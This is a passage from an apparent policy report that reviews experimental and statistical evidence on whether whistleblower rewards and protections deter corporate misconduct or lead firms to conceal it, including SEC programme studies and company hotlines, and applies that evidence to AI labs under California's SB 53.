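| Prosecutors investigate after a report | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct escapes detection | 29% | 38% |
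| Employers of low-productivity staff misbehave | 38% | 39% |
| Employers of high-productivity staff misbehave | 42% | 56% |

Protection increased reporting but did not reduce misconduct. The increase in the bottom row is not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that protection made conduct worse.

The deterrence condition from the economic models helps explain the result. With a gain of 50 and a fine of 60, misconduct is profitable unless the chance of detection exceeds 83%. The actual chance was 71% without protection and 62% with it. If prosecutors had kept investigating 93% of reports under protection, they would have caught about 87% of misconduct, just enough to make it unprofitable.

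Prosecutors had some reason to hold back from investigating. 71% of reports were true without protection for employees, but only 58% were true with it. A prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, 10 for investigating a guilty one, and 20 for ignoring a guilty one. If a share m of reports is true, a prosecutor loses 20 − 10m points on average by investigating and 20m by ignoring them, so investigating is better only when m exceeds two-thirds. A prosecutor who knew the true figures would have investigated reports from unprotected employees and ignored those from protected ones.

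False reports are only part of the explanation. In one further treatment, employees gained protection only if the prosecutor investigated, and in another only if the investigation also found misconduct. The stricter rule raised the share of true reports from 54% to 76%, but prosecutors investigated 79% of reports under both rules. Prosecutors under the stricter rule were less responsive to reports than those in the treatment without protection, where reports were slightly less reliable. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underrate reports from protected employees. Even so, employers misbehaved less under the stricter rule than under the looser one.

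Protection also had some deterrent effect when the researchers removed the employers' financial reason to replace low-productivity staff. Misconduct fell from 50% to 32% among employers of low-productivity staff and from 44% to 37% among other employers, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Judging by the published rates of reporting and investigation, the chance of detection was a little over 60% with or without protection. The employers who behaved better may have overestimated their chance of being caught, or they may have disliked being reported even when nothing came of it.

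SB 53's reasonable-cause test makes its protection less generous than that in the main treatment of the Hamburg experiment. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where making one can damage a career. AI researchers who can easily find another job would also have little need to report just to keep their current one. The prosecutors' behaviour in the experiment is harder to dismiss. If California's Attorney General receives many reports and investigates few, labs will learn that reports pose little danger to them, and will have less reason to improve their conduct or to hide it.

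### Rewards and public approval

In an experiment with 471 students in California, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) found that money changed employees' willingness to report more reliably than it changed managers' conduct. Each firm had a manager and two employees, and six other participants played the public. The members of a firm first solved puzzles together for shared earnings, which was meant to build some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's fund either by solving hard multiplication problems or by breaking the law. Breaking the law took 2 units from each member of the public. The employees shared half the fund, so they benefited from the crime.

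Reporting cost the employee 5 units, worth $2.50, and cost a guilty manager 14. The researchers varied whether a whistleblower also received a reward of 10, whether the public could send smiling or frowning faces to whistleblowers, and whether the public knew that the crime cost them money. They asked every employee in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law:

| Public knows of its losses | Public can send faces | Would report, no reward | Would report, with reward |
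|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four settings. Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why the fourth differed. Employees who knew the public was aware of its losses may already have felt a moral duty to report, and payment may have weakened that sense of duty. Each percentage comes from about 26 employees, so chance may also have contributed.

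When the public did not know that it was losing money, the prospect of being judged reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points. Employees seem to have feared looking disloyal, but they were mostly wrong, since over 70% of the public's responses to whistleblowers in those sessions were smiles and at most 11% were frowns. A report about an AI model often concerns harm that has not happened yet, so AI researchers may have similar doubts about how the public will see them.

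The experiment offers little evidence on deterrence, because only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law. Fewer did so when whistleblowers could earn a reward, but the difference is not statistically significant. Managers who were worse at multiplication, and so had less chance of doubling the fund legally, were more likely to break the law.

Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared rewards with other ways of encouraging reports. Fines for staying silent had the strongest effect, but rewards and even a simple command to report worked too. The effect of the command supports Arlen and Kornhauser's point about norms. Participants harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than those who were unaffected or had profited from it. AI lab employees who own shares in their company may be closer to those who profited. However, *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin's field experiment at the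 Afghan Ministry of Education, found that payment could backfire because people disliked being paid to harm their colleagues.

### Groups that choose their members

In these experiments, a computer matched participants with one another, whereas a real firm can choose its insiders. In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2013) studied groups whose members could lie for personal gain and report one another's lies. According to Butler and colleagues, a report led to a penalty for the whole group.

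When group membership was fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported lies, and groups formed in which lying was common. Even groups without any liars shunned people who had reported.

This is the best laboratory evidence that people who report are excluded, and it suggests that a firm may not need a deliberate policy of choosing loyal insiders, because colleagues may simply not invite a known whistleblower onto the next project. An employee would find that much harder to challenge in court than a dismissal. The behaviour of the honest groups also suggests that exclusion is not clear evidence of misconduct, since a team that leaves out a past whistleblower may have nothing to hide.

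However, the groups in this experiment were choosing whom to include, rather than who could see particular information. They could also judge people by their past behavior, whereas a lab that has never had a whistleblower must guess who would become one and may be wrong.

### Cartels that talk less

An experiment on price-fixing comes closer to showing that people communicate differently when communication becomes risky. For *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) recruited 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. In the main treatments, pairs of participants acted as competing firms and set prices from 0 to 12 over many rounds. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points a round. If both charged 9, each earned 180. If one charged 9 and the other undercut them by charging 7, the one charging 7 earned 296 and the one charging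 9 earned 20.

Before setting prices, the two could discuss them through the computer if both agreed to, which counted as forming a cartel. Cartels were legal in one treatment. In the others, the authorities had a 10% chance of detecting a cartel each round and fined each member 200 points. Members could also report the cartel themselves. Under plain fines, the member who reported still had to pay. Under leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing, and under the reward scheme that member also received the other's fine.

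| | Legal cartels | Fines | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price outside cartels | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Fines and leniency greatly reduced the number of cartels but did not bring prices below their level when cartels were legal. An authority that counted only cartels would have thought both policies successful. Only rewards clearly lowered prices. When rewards were offered, participants reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed, and many had apparently proposed a cartel just to betray their partner and collect the reward.

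The bottom row bears most directly on defensive secrecy. Under fines, pairs that were not in a cartel charged more than such pairs did when cartels were legal. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that some had replaced open agreement, which creates evidence, with tacit collusion, in which each keeps prices high and hopes that the other will follow. After a conviction under plain fines, pairs that did not form a new cartel cut their prices and then gradually raised them again, which fits this explanation. A lab's managers might likewise stop discussing a risk openly once each knows what the others prefer.

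This evidence is limited because the comparison figure of 3.5 comes from few rounds, as pairs outside cartels were rare when cartels were legal. Bigoni and colleagues also doubt that tacit collusion matters much in real cartels, which usually have more members and find it harder to coordinate without talking. A decision to release an AI model also involves many people, who would struggle to make it without discussing test results.

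Unexpectedly, the threat of a report also helped hold cartels together in the experiment. Under plain fines, 29% of participants whose partner alone had undercut the agreed price reported the cartel, although doing so lost them 200 points. When the researchers removed the option to report, average cartel prices in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6.

### Stakes, strangers and the missing option to conceal

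The sums at risk in these experiments were tiny. In Hamburg, dismissal cost an employee less than €3, and only if that round was one of the three the computer picked for payment, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. Dismissal also lasted only one round, after which the employee joined a new group with no damage to their reputation. We expect real employees to report less readily than these volunteers, and real protection to matter more to them, but we can't tell from either experiment by how much.

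The volunteers in these experiments were mostly strangers. The puzzles in California made members of a firm cooperate slightly better than members of the public in a later game, but that is a weak substitute for years of working together. The misconduct was also obvious to anyone who saw it. AI researchers often disagree about whether a decision is dangerous, and an employee who is unsure may ask colleagues before telling an official. The experiments leave out that conversation and the chance that it leads a manager to fix the problem.

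The most serious gap for studying defensive secrecy is that participants could not pay to hide evidence or limit who saw it. No published whistleblowing experiment, including any since 2024, appears to give the wrongdoer either option. Employers in Hamburg could respond to protection only by changing their conduct or accepting the risk.

The Hamburg figures allow a rough estimate of what hiding misconduct would have been worth to employers. The estimate assumes that an employer could misbehave unseen, and that an employee who saw nothing would report as often as one with an innocent employer. Without protection, hiding would cut the chance of detection from 71% to about 33%, worth 23 points to an employer facing a fine of 60. With protection, it would cut the chance only from 62% to about 46%, worth roughly 10 points, because so many employees reported even when they had seen no misconduct.

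On these figures, protection makes hiding less attractive, contrary to the earlier models. But this result depends on the false reports. Without them, and with prosecutors investigating 93% of reports in both cases, protection would make hiding more attractive, raising its value from about 31 points to about 41. AI researchers seem unlikely to report dangers they know nothing about, so these last figures are probably the better guide to how protection would affect a lab's incentive to hide.

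## Statistical studies of misconduct after whistleblower laws

Real companies, unlike the volunteers in those experiments, can hide their misconduct, which makes their response to whistleblower laws more informative but also harder to measure. For fraud,

detected fraud = actual fraud × share detected

In a hypothetical example, 10% of companies commit fraud and regulators catch 30% of them, or 3% of all companies. If a whistleblower law cuts fraud to 8% of companies and raises the detection rate to 40%, regulators catch 3.2% of all companies, so the law appears to have failed even though it reduced fraud. If companies instead commit as much fraud as before but hide it better, and the detection rate falls to 20%, regulators catch only 2% of all companies, so the law appears to have worked even though fraud hasn't fallen.

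Researchers have therefore looked for outcomes that they can measure whether or not anyone has caught the offender. The table ranks the main ones, starting with those that depend least on detection:

| Outcome | Role of detection | How hidden misconduct could still distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits in tax havens, and share prices of banks that help tax evaders | None | Evaders may move their money to another hiding place |
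| Companies' state tax avoidance | None | Companies may shift income to another state |
| Profits on share purchases that executives declare | None | Executives may trade through friends |
| Fraud-risk scores computed from company accounts | Researchers built the scores from cases that regulators had caught | Companies may switch to frauds that the scores miss |
| Misreporting at companies that an employee has accused | An employee must have come forward | Companies that silence their staff never enter the data |
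| Trades that regulators prosecuted | Regulators must have caught every offender | Careful offenders never enter the data |

### Paid whistleblowers and state pension funds

Most of the evidence concerns the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and it took effect in August 2011. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The programme is hard to evaluate because it applied to every public company in the United States at once, leaving no unaffected American companies for comparison.

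Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found a comparison group in the state versions of the False Claims Act. Their argument has four steps:

1. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws that rewarded people for reporting any kind of fraud against the state, including financial fraud.
2. State pension funds own shares in public companies. If one of these companies falsifies its accounts, it has arguably defrauded the state, so a whistleblower may be able to claim a reward from that state wherever the company is based.
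3. Between 2008 and 2010, some companies had a shareholder of this kind and so already faced paid whistleblowers. Others did not.
4. The SEC programme was a bigger change for the companies that had not faced paid whistleblowers before, so their fraud risk should have fallen further.

Suppose the average risk score falls from 1.00 to 0.95 at companies that already faced paid whistleblowers, and from 1.00 to 0.80 at the others. The drop of 0.05 in the first group presumably reflects whatever else was happening to American companies. Subtracting it from the drop of 0.20 in the second group gives 0.15 as the estimated effect of the SEC programme. If the programme also deterred some fraud in the first group, this estimate is too low.

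Berger and Lee estimate that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%, depending on the statistical model. They measure this likelihood with the F-score, so the accuracy of their estimate depends on how well that score tracks fraud.

### What the F-score measures

The F-score is a measure of fraud risk that Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. They compared the accounts of companies that the SEC had caught misstating their results with the accounts of other companies, and gave each warning sign a weight. Several of the signs involve accruals, which are amounts that a company records before the cash changes hands. Receivables, for instance, are sums that customers still owe. Soft assets are everything other than cash, property and equipment, and managers have more discretion over their value. With the weights that Lee (2017), in *Does the Threat of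 Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?*, an earlier version of the study, reproduces, the sum is:

constant + 0.79 × accruals + 2.518 × change in receivables + 1.191 × change in inventory + 1.979 × soft assets + 0.171 × change in cash sales − 0.932 × change in return on assets + 1.029 × new shares or debt

The F-score is this sum converted to a probability and divided by the average probability, 0.37%, so a company with a score of 1 is an average risk. Companies that the SEC caught had an average score of 1.9 while they were misstating their accounts, and about 1 in the three years afterwards. The model flags 70% of misstating companies.

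Lee found a 7% reduction, which lowers the average score from about 1 to 0.93 and the probability of a misstatement from 0.37% to about 0.34%. The change in probability is small in absolute terms, but it covers only misstatements serious enough for the SEC to catch and act on. Berger and Lee apply their percentages to fraud of all kinds. They use another research team's rough estimate that 11.2% of large public companies are committing fraud, and calculate that a 17% reduction, the middle of their range, would prevent fraud at 1.9% of these companies. This assumes that undetected fraud falls in the same proportion as the score, which nobody can check.

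The F-score is considerably better than a count of prosecutions for distinguishing deterrence from defensive secrecy, because managers can't lower it by hiding a fraud from their colleagues. The false figures must still appear in the published accounts, because the fraud is meant to mislead the people who read them. A company that invents a sale, for example, must also invent a customer who owes it money, which increases its receivables. Lee found that receivables and soft assets accounted for about 80% of the fall in the sum underlying the score, roughly what we would expect if managers had stopped exaggerating their sales.

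The score has weaknesses too, since it rises when managers stretch the accounting rules without breaking them, and it may respond to real changes in a business. To test whether companies had merely become more cautious, Lee looked at their later sales growth and found no decline. The score may also measure only the kinds of fraud that regulators know how to catch. Lee replies that even then a lower score would imply less fraud, because whistleblower laws should make detection more likely. That argument fails if companies learn to commit frauds that leave fewer traces in the accounts.

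### From 7% to 22%

The estimates grew considerably between Lee's thesis and the published article:

| | Lee (2017) | Berger and Lee (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of state laws on the F-score | 7% lower | 11.5% lower |
| Effect of the SEC programme on the F-score | 7% lower | 12% to 22% lower |
| Companies in the SEC comparison | 1,105 | Over 1,800 |
| Effect of the SEC programme on audit fees | 4% lower | None found |

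The article's larger estimates probably come from changes in the sample and models. The thesis included only companies with at least six years of data, with 223 newly facing paid whistleblowers and 882 in the comparison group. The article covers many more companies, as Chicago Booth Review reports, and gives results from several models. Both versions cover 2008 to 2014 for the SEC programme, so a longer period cannot explain the increase. The estimates seem to depend heavily on the choice of sample and model, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

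Lee had argued that threatened managers tightened their internal controls, which made audits easier and cheaper. The published article finds no effect on audit fees, so it no longer has this evidence about how the deterrence worked. Fraud may have fallen because managers stopped committing it rather than because they got better at finding it.

The results for the state laws, based on 3,164 companies between 2001 and 2010, raise a different doubt. For about 80% of the companies whose exposure changed, it changed because a pension fund bought their shares. It seems a little unlikely that managers noticed the purchase, looked up the law in the fund's state and realized that their employees could now claim a reward. If they did, we might expect large shareholdings to worry them more than small ones, but Lee found no difference. She takes this to mean that any exposure is enough. It could also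 mean that something else about companies that attract pension funds lowered their scores.

Lee tried to rule this out using states whose laws rewarded only reports of fraud against Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people on low incomes. Pension funds in those states also buy shares, but their purchases should not expose a company to rewards for reporting accounting fraud. The estimated effect there was about half as large and not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 372 companies the test could easily have missed a real effect. When Lee counted only the exposure that arose because a state had passed a law, the reduction was 9%, so pension funds' purchases do not seem to explain the result. The most persuasive detail is Berger and Lee's finding that the state laws had a stronger effect where whistleblowers stood to earn more.

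### Other evidence from company accounts

Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program on financial reporting securities violations*, reached a similar conclusion with different comparison groups. They described an earlier version in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). For a large sample of public companies between 2006 and 2014, they predicted each company's normal accruals from its cash flows, revenue and fixed assets, and treated any difference as a sign of aggressive accounting. These differences, called abnormal accruals, were about 11% lower after the programme began.

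A decline after the programme began could simply reflect the end of the financial crisis. Wiedman and Zhu therefore looked at health-care companies, whose employees could already earn rewards under the federal False Claims Act, and found no significant decline there. They also found a greater reduction at American companies than at Canadian ones. This is weaker evidence for the programme's effect than the health-care result, because the crisis was much worse in the United States and American accounts may have had more to recover from.

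The improvement was greater at companies with poor internal channels, where employees had more reason to go straight to the SEC. In the final paper, Wiedman and Zhu attribute the reduction in fraud risk to better internal whistleblower programmes and more capable audit committee members. This is evidence that the threat of outside reports deterred fraud, apparently by leading these companies to make internal reporting easier.

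One of their supporting results is more ambiguous. Companies disclosed fewer weaknesses in their own financial controls after the programme began, which could mean either that controls improved, as Wiedman and Zhu interpret it, or that managers looked less hard for weaknesses. According to Arlen's argument about monitoring, managers have a reason to look less hard when employees can report what they find.

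*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) uses whistleblower cases obtained from the US government to compare companies accused by employees with other companies. Misreporting and aggressive tax practices fell significantly at the accused companies after the allegation, and the effect lasted at least two years beyond the year it was made. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde explains that managers learn from a complaint that the SEC and other agencies may look at them more closely.

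The main threat to this result is regression to the mean. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the accused companies tended to be much more likely than others to misreport before the employee came forward. Companies doing unusually badly tend to improve whether or not anyone complains, and a comparison group corrects for this only if its companies were doing equally badly. Wilde's result also concerns companies that already know they have been accused, whereas a law is meant to influence companies that have not been accused.

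### Executives who trade on secrets

Insider trading, in which an executive uses confidential information to buy or sell the company's shares, may involve only one person and leave no obvious paper trail, whereas accounting fraud usually takes several people and multiple false documents. Insider trading is therefore a useful test of whether whistleblowers can deter misconduct that few colleagues see.

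Raleigh (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, measured the profits that executives made in the 180 days after buying their own company's shares. To separate the whistleblower programme from the rest of Dodd-Frank, he identified companies that it should have affected most and compared their executives with others. After Dodd-Frank, profits fell by more at these companies, and the size of the difference depended on how he chose them:

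- by 0.06% a day at companies that had lobbied against the programme;
- by about 0.10% a day in industries with heavy lobbying against it;
- by 0.03% a day at companies with weak internal channels;
- by 0.06% a day at companies whose share price had risen around the programme's adoption, a sign that investors expected them to benefit from closer oversight.

A difference of 0.06% a day comes to about 6% over 100 trading days. Among companies that had lobbied against the programme, those with weak internal channels showed a reduction of 0.08%, while those with strong channels showed no significant reduction.

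Raleigh uses lobbying against the SEC's whistleblower programme as a measure of a company's exposure to it. The companies that lobbied had argued that paying employees to contact the SEC would undermine their internal channels, but Raleigh cites research by Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman showing that those channels were weaker than the ones at similar companies. The companies may therefore have opposed the programme because they had more to fear from it.

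Raleigh also found that executives sold fewer shares in the 20 trading days before bad earnings news or an unpopular merger announcement. The journal version, Raleigh (2023), reports the same pattern for both purchases and sales. The main weakness is that his data cover only trades that executives declare, so an executive who began passing tips to a friend would appear to have stopped. The 20-day window would also exclude an executive who sold 25 days before bad news instead of 15. Raleigh mentions Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's study of insider trades that the SEC prosecuted, which found that offenders changed the timing of their trades after Dodd-Frank and made fewer large ones. That study covers only people who were caught, but it suggests that some insiders became more careful instead of stopping.

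### Money that leaves after a leak

Heinrich Kieber's leak of customer files from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, which became public in February 2008, was the first of its kind from a bank in a tax haven. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2021) studies how the leak affected other banks and their customers. Its results depend less on misconduct being detected than those of any of the accounting studies, because bank share prices and a country's bank deposits can be measured without knowing who has evaded tax.

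The EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals* reports that shares in Swiss banks associated with tax evasion lost 2.2% of their value over the first four days. The banks most deeply involved lost the most. The EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* notes that other news stories about tax evasion had not had this effect, so bad publicity alone probably does not explain the drop. Foreign-owned deposits in tax havens also began to fall abnormally in the first quarter of 2008.

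The financial crisis, which was under way at the time, is the obvious alternative explanation for the fall in deposits. But a general flight from these banks should also have reduced the deposits that banks held with one another, and those showed no similar drop. The fall also began before the US legal case against the Swiss bank UBS in August 2008, and before other governments put decisive pressure on tax havens to share information in April 2009.

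Most of the customers who moved their money had not had their files leaked, so they seem to have reacted to the prospect of a leak at their own bank. A lab might react the same way to a disclosure at a competitor. Later bank leaks had similar but smaller effects, perhaps because customers had already adjusted to the risk.

Some of the customers may have declared their money, while others may have moved it into property, shell companies or other assets that deposit statistics don't cover. The study is good evidence that exposure made one form of tax evasion less attractive, but it can't show how much evasion stopped altogether.

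In 2010, New York extended its False Claims Act to reward people who reported corporate income-tax violations. *The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws* examined companies operating in New York and neighbouring states and found that the law reduced state tax avoidance. Aruhn Venkat, a co-author, told Whistleblower Network News (*Study finds immense deterrence effect from tax whistleblower law*) that passing the law was enough to deter companies, and that publicity about individual cases added to the effect. A company could also have responded by moving some of its activity out of New York, which would reduce its exposure there without making it more honest.

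The effect was greater at companies that granted employees fewer stock options. AI labs pay their researchers partly in equity, which is a reason to expect weaker deterrence at labs.

### Companies that moved their accountants

*Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*, a working paper by Lin, Song and Wang (2025), contains the most direct statistical evidence of defensive secrecy. Unlike the studies discussed so far, it measured whether companies reduced the number of people who could report them. The sample was listed companies with headquarters outside the United States but operations inside it, from 2005 to 2015. Lin, Song and Wang compared companies registered with the SEC, which fell under its whistleblower programme, with unregistered ones.

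After the programme began, the registered companies cut their number of accountants in the United States by 7.0% relative to the comparison companies. General cutbacks do not explain this, because the companies' sales and number of other employees in the United States did not change significantly, and they made no fewer acquisitions.

Registered companies hired fewer new accountants in the United States but kept more of their existing ones, especially senior ones. Lin and colleagues reason that a new recruit has little loyalty to the company and will soon know its secrets, while a dismissed accountant already knows them and has a grievance. This resembles the worked example in which a firm picks insiders who are less likely to report, although here the companies did so through recruitment.

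The reduction was larger at companies with greater exposure to corruption, which had more to hide, and at those that depended more on the American market, which had more to lose. It was also larger where the home country's regulators cooperated less with American ones. Companies hired more accountants outside the United States, but favoured their home countries only where corruption was high or cooperation was weak. Ordinary cost-cutting would not obviously produce this pattern.

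Their accounts also became less reliable. F-scores and abnormal accruals worsened, particularly at companies with larger American operations. Berger and Lee found the opposite for companies based in the United States. Lin and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, but it fits the concern that a firm may restrict what people know and continue the misconduct.

Their study has its own weaknesses. Companies choose whether to register with the SEC, and those that do must also comply with other American rules, some of which became stricter in the same period. They infer the motive from staffing figures, without an admission from any manager. Moving accountants abroad also does not remove the risk of a report. Chicago Booth Review describes a former surgeon in Brazil who earned $4.5 million from the SEC for reporting kickbacks at the Brazilian unit of an American medical-device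 company.

Lin and colleagues think that companies based in the United States behaved differently partly because they have to keep most of their accountants at home. Secrecy costs less for a multinational with offices in many countries. In the earlier worked example, a firm for which secrecy cost 15 chose secret misconduct when each informed person's chance of reporting was between about 0.18% and 2.8%. If secrecy cost only 5, the range would widen to about 0.06% to 4.2%. The same whistleblower law could therefore deter misconduct at one company and lead another to conceal it.

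AI labs also have staff in several countries and could in principle move sensitive safety testing out of a jurisdiction that protects whistleblowers. But that would mean moving specialists they struggle to recruit anywhere, so it may cost them more than hiring accountants elsewhere cost these companies.

### Rewards and protection

The state laws, the SEC programme and New York's tax law pay whistleblowers, whereas SB 53 and the federal AI bill only protect them. The 12% to 22% reduction is therefore not a sound forecast for AI labs.

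The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already forbade public companies to retaliate against employees who reported financial fraud, and it covered both groups of companies in Berger and Lee's study throughout the period. Their estimate therefore measures what happened when rewards were added to existing protection, not how much fraud the act had deterred by itself. Lee suspected that protection alone was too weak to persuade employees to risk their careers.

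As Raleigh explains, the 2011 changes under Dodd-Frank included more than rewards. They also gave whistleblowers a formal route to the SEC, let them take retaliation complaints to a federal court, and doubled the back pay they could recover. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from features that the federal AI bill shares with Dodd-Frank, such as double back pay, but the studies do not separate the effects of these features from those of the rewards.

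Larger rewards produce more reports. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021) studied what happened after appeals court decisions made whistleblowing under the federal False Claims Act more lucrative. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a higher percentage of them, which suggests that the extra cases were not just opportunistic. The study measures reports rather than misconduct, so it doesn't show whether larger rewards deter misconduct.

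Rewards without protection did badly in the SEC's previous scheme for reporting insider trading. Raleigh recounts that it offered up to 10% of the offender's profits, did not guarantee payment even for a successful tip, and gave no protection against retaliation. Few people had heard of it. In about 20 years it attracted 35 claims and paid five people a total of $159,537. A 1997 study found that insiders sold fewer shares before bad earnings news after the law that created the scheme, but the same law also increased the maximum fine and prison sentence. Those increases are more likely explanations than a reward hardly anyone claimed.

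Wilde's study comes closest to testing protection without rewards. According to Constantine Cannon's *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*, an article by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, he used records of employee retaliation from 2003 to 2010, before the SEC's reward programme opened. Misreporting declined in his sample, which suggests that companies can respond to unpaid whistleblowers. But every company in the accused group had already had a whistleblower, so the result does not show whether protection encouraged people to come forward.

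Protection alone might do more in AI than it did in accounting. Lee notes that most whistleblowers act for ethical reasons, and the 2024 open letter suggests that some AI researchers feel strongly enough to speak out without payment. The money they would have to give up could still keep them quiet. On balance, we expect a smaller deterrent effect than Berger and Lee measured, although we cannot tell from these studies how much smaller.

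### Records that companies have to keep

Law and accounting practice require public companies to put some things in writing. A company must publish accounts and have an outside auditor examine them, and under Sarbanes-Oxley its managers must report on its financial controls. Executives must declare trades in their own company's shares. The studies of accounting and insider trading were possible because honest and dishonest companies alike produce these records.

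The records also make secrecy less useful. A finance director who discusses a false sale only in person still has to enter it in the books. The following year, the auditor may ask why the customer has not paid. An employee who suspects fraud can compare the entry with the warehouse's shipments and report the discrepancy to the SEC without having been at the meeting where managers agreed to lie.

Decisions about AI safety seldom leave a matching entry of this kind. If managers decide not to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the omission need not create a discrepancy elsewhere in the lab's records. If a researcher objects in conversation to a release, it looks the same afterwards as one that nobody opposed. SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to check a lab's published risk summaries against the raw results. Financial records are of little help either, since a lab may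 earn more from a model that it has tested badly.

The studies mostly found deterrence in a field where concealment is difficult, and the clearest signs of defensive secrecy came from companies that could conceal more easily. An AI lab can restrict access to a test result, or decide not to run the test, without falsifying any document. So even if AI whistleblower laws increased exposure by as much as the SEC programme did, labs would probably be deterred less than American public companies were, and would conceal more.

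Researchers could not simply repeat Berger and Lee's study with AI labs either. They would need an equivalent of the F-score, computed from records that every lab has to publish, and no such measure of unsafe conduct exists. They would need far more companies, too. Only a handful of developers train models large enough for SB 53 to apply, so one lab with a new chief executive or a serious accident could change the average more than the law does. Companies in Lee's data also took two to three years on average to respond to the state laws, and a lab may replace its models several times in that period.

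## Hotlines, pay and confidentiality agreements inside companies

If the SEC's programme deterred accounting fraud, as Berger and Lee concluded, managers must have changed something inside their companies. They may have made it easier for staff to raise problems internally, so that fewer people needed to go to the SEC. They may also have discouraged reports by paying staff in a form that a scandal would make worthless or by having them sign confidentiality agreements.

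The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies in the United States to let employees submit concerns about accounting confidentially and anonymously. Most do this through a hotline (a telephone number, web page or email address) and hire another company to run it. Companies also have a financial reason to set one up. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) explains that courts can cut a company's fine by up to 95% if it had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. But prosecutors have usually relied on the company's own evidence that its programme works, so a hotline that does not work in practice may still earn some of the same credit.

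### What a high number of reports means

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 public companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline provider, which withheld names and the text of the reports. About 55% of reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% business integrity, 12% misuse of company assets and 8% workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the only subject for which the law requires a reporting channel.

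Companies whose staff filed more reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), in which Stubben and Welch summarise an earlier version covering over 900 companies, gives the size of the difference. The figures are for an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the step from an average company to one that uses its hotline more than five-sixths of companies do:

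| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

These results make sense if we separate the number of problems from the share that staff report. Suppose one company has 50 problems and its staff report 60% of them, while another has 100 and its staff report 10%. The first receives 30 reports and the second 10. If managers fix everything they hear about, the first company has 20 problems left and the second 90. Anyone who used the number of reports to measure wrongdoing would wrongly conclude that the first company had more of it.

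Some executives make this mistake about their own companies. In an article for NAVEX, Stubben and Welch write that many leadership teams had a "goal" of receiving no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees about the hotline. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

The association does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines heavily were also older and more profitable, and good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. On the other hand, serious misconduct produces both reports and lawsuits, which may hide part of any benefit. Hotlines may also reduce lawsuits by giving a company early warning, so that it can pay off a complainant or prepare its defence without changing its conduct. But if companies mainly used hotlines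 to contain complaints, we might expect fewer employees to report to regulators, and the 2018 version found no association between hotline use and outside reports.

Two other findings are more compatible with defensive secrecy. Companies with more discretionary accruals, a sign that managers are manipulating earnings, used their hotlines less. Either the hotlines prevented manipulation, or managers who manipulated earnings did not promote the hotlines. Accounting reports also fell as a share of all hotline reports after Dodd-Frank began to reward people for going to the SEC. Employees may have taken these concerns to the SEC instead, or had fewer of them because fraud had declined. But Stubben and Welch point out that a hotline creates "a digital paper trail that could be subpoenaed in litigation", so managers may also have become less keen to receive these reports, which is the same problem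 Arlen identifies with monitoring.

### A researcher tests company hotlines

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether company hotlines worked by using them. For *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), he contacted nearly 250 companies drawn at random from two stock indices of large and medium-sized American companies. He made four anonymous inquiries to each company over two months, about bribery, accounting manipulation, harassment and discrimination. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member wanted his child's school to use the company's car park, and the council might later make zoning decisions that affected the company. Soltes framed each inquiry as a request for guidance so that the company had something to answer, and allowed two weeks for a reply.

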